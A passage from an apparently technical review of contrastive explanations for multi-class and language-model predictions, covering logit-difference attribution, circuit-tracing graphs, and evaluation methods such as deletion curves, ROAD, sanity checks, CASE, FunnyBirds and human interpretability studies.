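Choosing a foil is even harder when the classes are the tokens in a language model's vocabulary. The next token has to fit the grammar, the topic and the meaning, and an explanation of a single logit combines the evidence for all three.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Gradient × input on the output for the predicted word usually gives the most credit to the word just before it, here "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but "crying" or "walking" would fit equally well. When "barking" is contrasted with the foil "crying", the explanation highlights "dog", because dogs bark more often than they cry. With "walking" as the foil, it highlights "stop", because people usually want to stop something unpleasant.

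To get these results, Yin and Neubig replace the output for the target with the difference between the outputs for the target and the foil. If the outputs are logits, this difference is the margin, which language model researchers usually call the logit difference. Yin and Neubig make this replacement when computing gradient × input, the size of the gradient, and the effect of erasing each word.

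Their first test used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "themselves" and "herself", where grammar permits only one of the two. A rule identified the earlier word that determines the correct choice. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, both small by current standards, the contrastive versions generally gave this word more credit than the ordinary versions did, and the ordinary versions did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage was greater when the deciding word was further from the prediction. This test is the best case for a contrastive method because the foils differ from the target only in the grammatical property under study, whereas a poorly chosen foil would mix several differences again.

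They also ran a user study with ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 considered more likely. The study collected 4,000 answers:

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
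| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Making the explanations contrastive raised the students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method, which Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. With erasure, it also raised the share of explanations the students rated useful by 18 points, a much larger gain than in accuracy. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students were right only 52% of the time even with contrastive explanations, little better than guessing. The study supports a small benefit for people who choose between two given words, but it did not test whether people can find the right foil in a whole vocabulary.

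Yin and Neubig also looked for foils that could share an explanation. For each target word, they computed explanations against 10,000 foils in 500 sentences and grouped the foils with similar explanations. For the target "he", one group was female pronouns. For "black", one group contained other colours and another contained words such as "Asian", "Italian" and "European". The evidence needed to explain a target therefore depends on which of its meanings is in question. A few such groups could replace thousands of separate comparisons, although some groups were mostly common words such as "the", "to" and "a".

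#### Output logits in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* to trace a prediction through the layers of a language model. They train a dictionary of sparse features to imitate the model's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. For one prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output logits. The result is a network of nodes and weighted connections that ends in a few candidate tokens.

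By default, the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) selects these candidates by taking the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches 95%, with a maximum of ten. A simple prediction set uses the same rule without the maximum. If the model is very uncertain, the ten tokens may cover much less than 95%, and the graph then leaves out many plausible continuations.

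A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes. To find them, they take the absolute value of each connection, rescale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1, and follow all direct and indirect paths to the candidate tokens. They weight each candidate by its probability. Unlike the weighted contrast, this calculation does not subtract one candidate's evidence from another's.

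For the toy photograph, the 95% rule would select beagle and foxhound. Dog shape would receive 86% of the influence and small size 14%, even though dog shape has no effect on the choice between the two breeds. Centring the logits on the class mean would change the figures to 59% for dog shape, 29% for small size and 12% for the cat-like face. Dog shape would still have the most influence, because centring removes only what all the classes share, and the two dog classes share more than that.

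In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "in an acronym" raise the logit of "DAG" and presumably those of other acronym endings too. If so, they help explain why the model outputs an acronym ending but not why that ending is "DAG".

Centring still matters in language models because the whole vocabulary can share a large part of each token's weight vector, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found in models trained with Adam. The project description of *circuit-tracer* gives the rule for selecting tokens but does not mention centring. Centring makes no difference to a comparison between two tokens, because the shared part cancels. The tool also accepts a direction as its target, so a user who has already chosen a foil can trace w_a − w_b through the model.

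## Testing explanations of multi-class decisions

An explanation can look convincing and still misdescribe the classifier. For a two-class model, a test mainly has to check whether the highlighted features affect the single margin. With more classes, it must also check whether the explanation changes in the right way when the target class changes. In a two-class problem, this change happens almost automatically. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of explanations for time series, reports that the maps for the two classes are nearly inverted. With many classes, the maps for any two of them, such as "beagle" and "foxhound", have no such fixed relation.

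A test must also distinguish features the classifier uses from those that only correlate with a class, such as a collar that beagles often wear but the classifier ignores. Most tests therefore change the image, the network or the training labels and compare the outcome with the explanation.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes pixels one step at a time, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and records the target class's probability after each step. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly and leave a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from an uninformative image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

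Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, used both tests to compare six attribution methods on ImageNet. On ResNet-101, integrated gradients scored 0.40 for insertion and 0.39 for deletion. The two tests can rank methods differently. Guided integrated gradients, which changes the path from baseline to image, did better than SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, on insertion (0.38 against 0.18) but worse on deletion (0.58 against 0.51). Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, warn that such measures can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, which makes rankings based on them untrustworthy.

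Both tests usually follow the score of one class. In the toy classifier, the choice of score decides which explanation wins. Attributing the beagle logit puts dog shape first, then small size and the cat-like face. Attributing the margin over foxhound puts small size first, with the other two tied at zero (below, dog shape goes second). Deleting the features in these orders gives the following areas, where lower is better:

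| Explanation | Scored by beagle logit | Scored by beagle probability | Scored by margin over foxhound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of the beagle logit | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Attribution of the margin | 1.58 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The margin attribution performs best only when the margin is also the score, and this result is circular. With a linear final layer, deleting feature i lowers the margin between a and b by exactly (w_a − w_b)_i·h_i, which is the feature's attribution. Deleting the features with the largest attributions first therefore gives the lowest possible margin after every step, whatever the network's weights are. In a deep network, pixels interact, so the margin attribution isn't guaranteed to perform best, but a method that attributes the margin still has an advantage over one that attributes something else. The pixel test of the weighted contrast had the same weakness.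 It is fairer to compare only methods that attribute the same quantity, such as two ways of dividing one margin among the pixels.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that insertion and deletion do not measure whether an explanation distinguishes a class from a similar one. They propose four new scores for contrastive and group-level explanations. One of these, the Contrastive Contrastivity Score, evaluates a map that explains why the classifier chose class B over class A. To compute it, they black out the most important 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and take the area under the curve of p_A − p_B. The score is high if the removed regions favoured B.

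Scoring the difference between two classes matches the question better than scoring a single class does, but it also favours methods that attribute that difference. Using a difference of probabilities adds another problem, because other classes affect it. Removing dog shape from the toy photograph narrows the gap between beagle and foxhound from 0.44 to 0.26, so dog shape would be counted as separating the breeds even though removing it leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Scoring the margin would avoid this, although Elisha and colleagues prefer probabilities because they are bounded and easier to interpret.

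### Retraining after removal

A photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels looks unlike anything in the training set. The prediction may change because the image is strange, not because the missing pixels mattered. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by training a new classifier on images that already have the pixels removed:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image.
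2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with a constant colour.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered images and measure its accuracy.

A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method. However, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains, the new classifier can learn to predict the class from the mask, the pattern of removed pixels. Suppose the classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good map removes the object, which leaves a hole on the same side. The new classifier can predict the class from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

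Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much this matters on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any pixel values. For one attribution method it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They describe the leak with mutual information, where C is the class, M the mask and x' the altered image:

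I(x'; C) = I(C; x' | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x')

The left side determines how accurate the new classifier can be. The test is supposed to measure only the first term on the right, the class information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the class information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that the altered image does not reveal. If every removed pixel has the same reserved colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and the result includes the whole second term.

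The leak conflicts with the requirement that explanations depend on the class. Maps for beagles and foxhounds should have different shapes when the evidence for the breeds lies in different places, but those shapes help the new classifier identify the breed.

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by filling the holes less conspicuously. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the direct neighbours and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, and add a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. To check the effect, they ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and calculated the correlations between the rankings:

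| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important pixels removed first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, the order of removal completely changed the ranking of attribution methods. In an illustrated comparison of four, one variant of integrated gradients ranked last when the most important pixels were removed first, but ranked top when the least important were removed first. When removed pixels were filled with the average of their neighbours, retraining hardly changed the rankings, so Rong and colleagues leave out retraining. Their test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), took 33 seconds per method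 instead of about 65 minutes. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD to the standard curves for this reason.

ROAD applies only to images, because averaging neighbours makes sense for pixels but not for the columns of a table. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that scores still change when the maps are blurred or processed in other ways unrelated to the classifier. The higher correlations show that different versions of the test agree more often, but a remaining bias that they share could also cause this agreement.

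Even with a better fill, retraining measures only whether the images still contain information about the class, not whether the original classifier used what was removed. Suppose collars and body size both identify a beagle, and the original classifier uses only size. Removing the pixels marked by a correct map removes the evidence of size, but the retrained classifier learns to use the collar and stays accurate, so the correct map scores badly.

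### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps by altering the network rather than the image. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared each new map with the original. Replacing the final layer alone makes every class vector w_k meaningless, so if an explanation of "beagle" barely changes, it can't depend on what the network learned about beagles.

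In a second experiment, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. A map that looks the same for this network and for a normally trained one can't explain how the images relate to their classes.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, produced nearly the same maps when random weights replaced the trained ones, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a trained network nor labels.

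In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, a bird in the photograph remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, because both methods multiply by the input. But the signs changed, and when they ranked the pixels by signed value, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A reader who looks only at the bird's outline would miss this change, which matters when comparing classes because the sign separates evidence for the target from evidence for the foil.

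Failing these tests can rule out an explanation method, but passing them doesn't show that the method is right. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of satellite and aerial images, points out that random maps can score highly when a test gives higher scores to maps that change under randomisation. Random maps change every time they are generated, even if the network stays the same. The tests also vary the network while keeping the class fixed, so they provide little evidence about whether one network's maps differ between classes.

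### Comparing the maps for two classes

A simple way to check class sensitivity is to compute saliency maps for two classes on the same image and measure how similar they are. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) compares the most probable class with the least probable one. With 1,000 classes this is an easy test, since the least probable class usually has little in common with the image. Comparing the two most probable classes is a harder test.

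Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compare the two most probable classes. For each image they take the top 5% of pixels in each map and calculate the share that the maps have in common. A method passes if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the median overlap is 50% or more. They sampled 1,000 validation images per network and dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly. On ImageNet, the results were:

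| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but here it fails on three of four networks. The result also depends on which layer is used. DenseNet's last convolutional layer has fewer than 20 active channels for a typical class. When Williamson and colleagues switched to the normalisation layer just before the final average, where nearly all channels are active, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed.

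A correct map can still fail this test. If beagle and foxhound are the top two classes and both logits depend on dog shape, correct maps of the two logits should overlap heavily. Conversely, a map of the margin passes automatically, because the beagle-foxhound map is the negative of the foxhound-beagle map, so the top pixels of one are the bottom pixels of the other. Two unrelated random maps would also pass, since they would share only about 5% of their top pixels. Low overlap is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a map meant to separate two classes, as *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* also points out.

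CASE, Williamson and colleagues' method, starts from the gradient of the target logit and removes its component along the average gradient of the three classes most often confused with the target. Unlike subtracting logits, this can give a different result when the same term is added to every class's logit. With foxhound as the only contrast class, the toy beagle weights (3, 1, 0) become (0.6, 1.8, 0), so dog shape still contributes to the explanation. In the equivalent classifier with beagle weights (0, 1, 0) and foxhound weights (0, −1, 0), the same procedure gives (0, 0, 0). Williamson and colleagues checked for such empty results and found none in 4,774 maps, but the example shows that CASE can explain two classifiers differently even when their predictions are identical.

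They also deleted the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in confidence. CASE was about level with the other methods on DenseNet and ResNet. On VGG, deleting its pixels lowered confidence by 0.132, less than for LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147). The paper's text says Grad-CAM++ also did better on VGG, but its table gives Grad-CAM++ only 0.102. As the toy photograph suggests, such results need not count against a contrastive map. Removing dog shape lowers the beagle probability more than removing small size does, even though only small size separates the two breeds.

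So far, few benchmarks appear to score sensitivity to the target class. CASE and *Rethinking Saliency Maps* are the clearest recent examples, and both use photographs for which nobody knows the correct explanation.

### Synthetic birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-generated birds of 50 species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, drawn from 2,592 possible ones. People can see and name these parts, and an experimenter can remove a whole part cleanly by rendering the same scene without it.

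The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so the network has seen such images before. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training label marks all those species as equally valid. Training on these birds avoids the unfamiliar images that ordinary deletion tests produce, without requiring a new classifier for every explanation method.

Every complete image of a species shows all five of its parts, so each part can correlate with the class even if the network relies on only one or two. To find which parts matter, Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time and measure how much the target logit falls. Their single-deletion score is the rank correlation between these falls and the importance the explanation gives each part, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

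The test for different targets uses two other species that each share exactly two parts with the bird in the image, with no overlap between the pairs. For example, one species might share the beak and wings, and the other the feet and tail. The explanation for the first species should then give more importance to the beak and wings, and less to the feet and tail, than the explanation for the second. Hesse and colleagues use only images on which the network's own outputs respond this way.

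This test compares the same parts across two maps, so adding the same amount to every class's map doesn't affect the result. An explanation that ignores the class scores 0 because neither map is higher than the other, while independent random maps would score about 0.5. Single deletion lacks this protection because it uses only the target logit.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, scored best overall. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. The order of the methods changed from one network to another. The methods often found the important regions, but all of them did poorly at ranking the parts by their actual effect.

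Tests on the dataset also revealed errors in an explanation method designed for pairs of classes. Counterfactual visual explanations swap regions between two images until the predicted class changes. For birds seen from the same angle that differed in about four parts, an average of 2.75 swaps exchanged parts that didn't match. Some swapped part of an eye for part of a neck. Such a swap may change the prediction without showing how the species differ.

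These results come from simple artificial birds, and Hesse and colleagues recommend using the dataset alongside tests on natural photographs. Deleting one part at a time also assumes that the parts act independently. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, deleting each one separately could make both look unimportant.

### Testing a feature once the true label is known

Some properties have no removable part. To make a skin lesion less symmetrical, an experimenter would also have to change its outline, area and perhaps its colour. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, propose a test that needs no intervention. It requires only the value X of the feature, the network's output P and the true label GT for many images. The feature counts as relevant if:

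X and P are statistically dependent, given GT

Conditioning on the label removes the correlation that arises because the feature and the output both depend on the class. If beagles wear collars more often than foxhounds, collars correlate with the beagle score across all images. Among images of beagles alone, collars should not correlate with the score if the network does not use them and nothing else that affects the score varies with them.

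Reimers and colleagues first tried this on a case with a known answer, a tiny network trained to separate images of a box from images of a cross. The network had a single filter of 3 × 2 pixels, so it could detect only one pattern, though seven patterns could separate the classes. All seven correlated almost perfectly with the output (squared correlations of at least 0.978). Within each class, only the pattern in the filter still predicted the output (p < 0.001, compared with 0.38 to 0.98 for the other six).

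They then examined a skin-lesion classifier that produces separate scores for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They tested the symmetry of the lesion's outline, which dermatologists use in diagnosis. Symmetry was relevant to the seborrheic keratosis score (p = 0.022), but they found no evidence that it was relevant to the melanoma score (p = 0.632). A single answer about whether the classifier uses symmetry would have hidden this difference.

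The evidence is modest. A p-value of 0.022 is only just below the 0.025 threshold that a correction for two tests would require. A high p-value does not prove independence, and Reimers and colleagues did not test whether the two scores differ in their dependence on symmetry.

In a larger experiment, they applied the test to a network that recognises 80 kinds of object in photographs. The object's area was relevant for 73 of them. Its horizontal position (left or right half) mattered for only one class, computer mice, while its vertical position (upper or lower half) mattered for 25. This difference is plausible because training included images flipped from left to right. No heatmap could provide this result, since position is not a region of the image.

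The conclusion assumes that the true label is the only common cause of the feature and the output. Real images often violate this assumption. If symmetrical lesions within one diagnosis also tend to be small, and the network uses size, symmetry will appear relevant. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that the test also can't distinguish a feature from an invertible function of it, and that it flags any feature that contains a relevant one.

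The test can also miss a feature the classifier uses. In Haufe and colleagues' example, a classifier adds x_1 and x_2 to recover the label exactly. Its output is constant once the label is known, so it shows no remaining dependence on x_2, even though the classifier uses x_2. For a question about two classes, the margin is safer to test than a single logit.

### Whether people can recognise the features

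A feature that passes all these tests may still mean nothing to a person. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied this with six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks: DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images and text.

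The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and a linear ImageNet classifier on its outputs. For each of 559 images, they selected the three dictionary elements that contributed most to the prediction. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated an element, heatmaps of where it fired, and an artificial image generated to activate it. They then did one of two tasks:

- **Localizability.** They clicked where they expected the element to fire in a new photograph. A score of 50 corresponds to chance.
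- **Semanticity.** They described the element in their own words. One score measures how well a description matches the images, and another measures how far different people's descriptions agree.

The older method showed people two new images and asked which one activated the feature. Colin and colleagues found that people could often succeed by elimination. Even when the example images carried almost no information, participants chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting for these baselines reversed the ranking of the two networks.

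The new study analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants:

| Model | Localizability | Match to images | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

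All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size trained with labels, on localizability and both measures of the descriptions. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but these had the lowest localizability and agreement, so people can feel sure about a feature they have misunderstood.

Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance at classification, segmentation, or grouping the parts of an object. Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish this. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in size to be significant. The correlations with classification and segmentation were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so the data do not rule out a trade-off. The clearest predictor of interpretability was how tightly a feature's activity was confined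 to one part of the image, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 across the three measures.

The study chose features by their importance to each prediction, not by whether they distinguish the target class from a close competitor. People might easily recognise "dog" but still not understand the feature that distinguishes a beagle from a foxhound.
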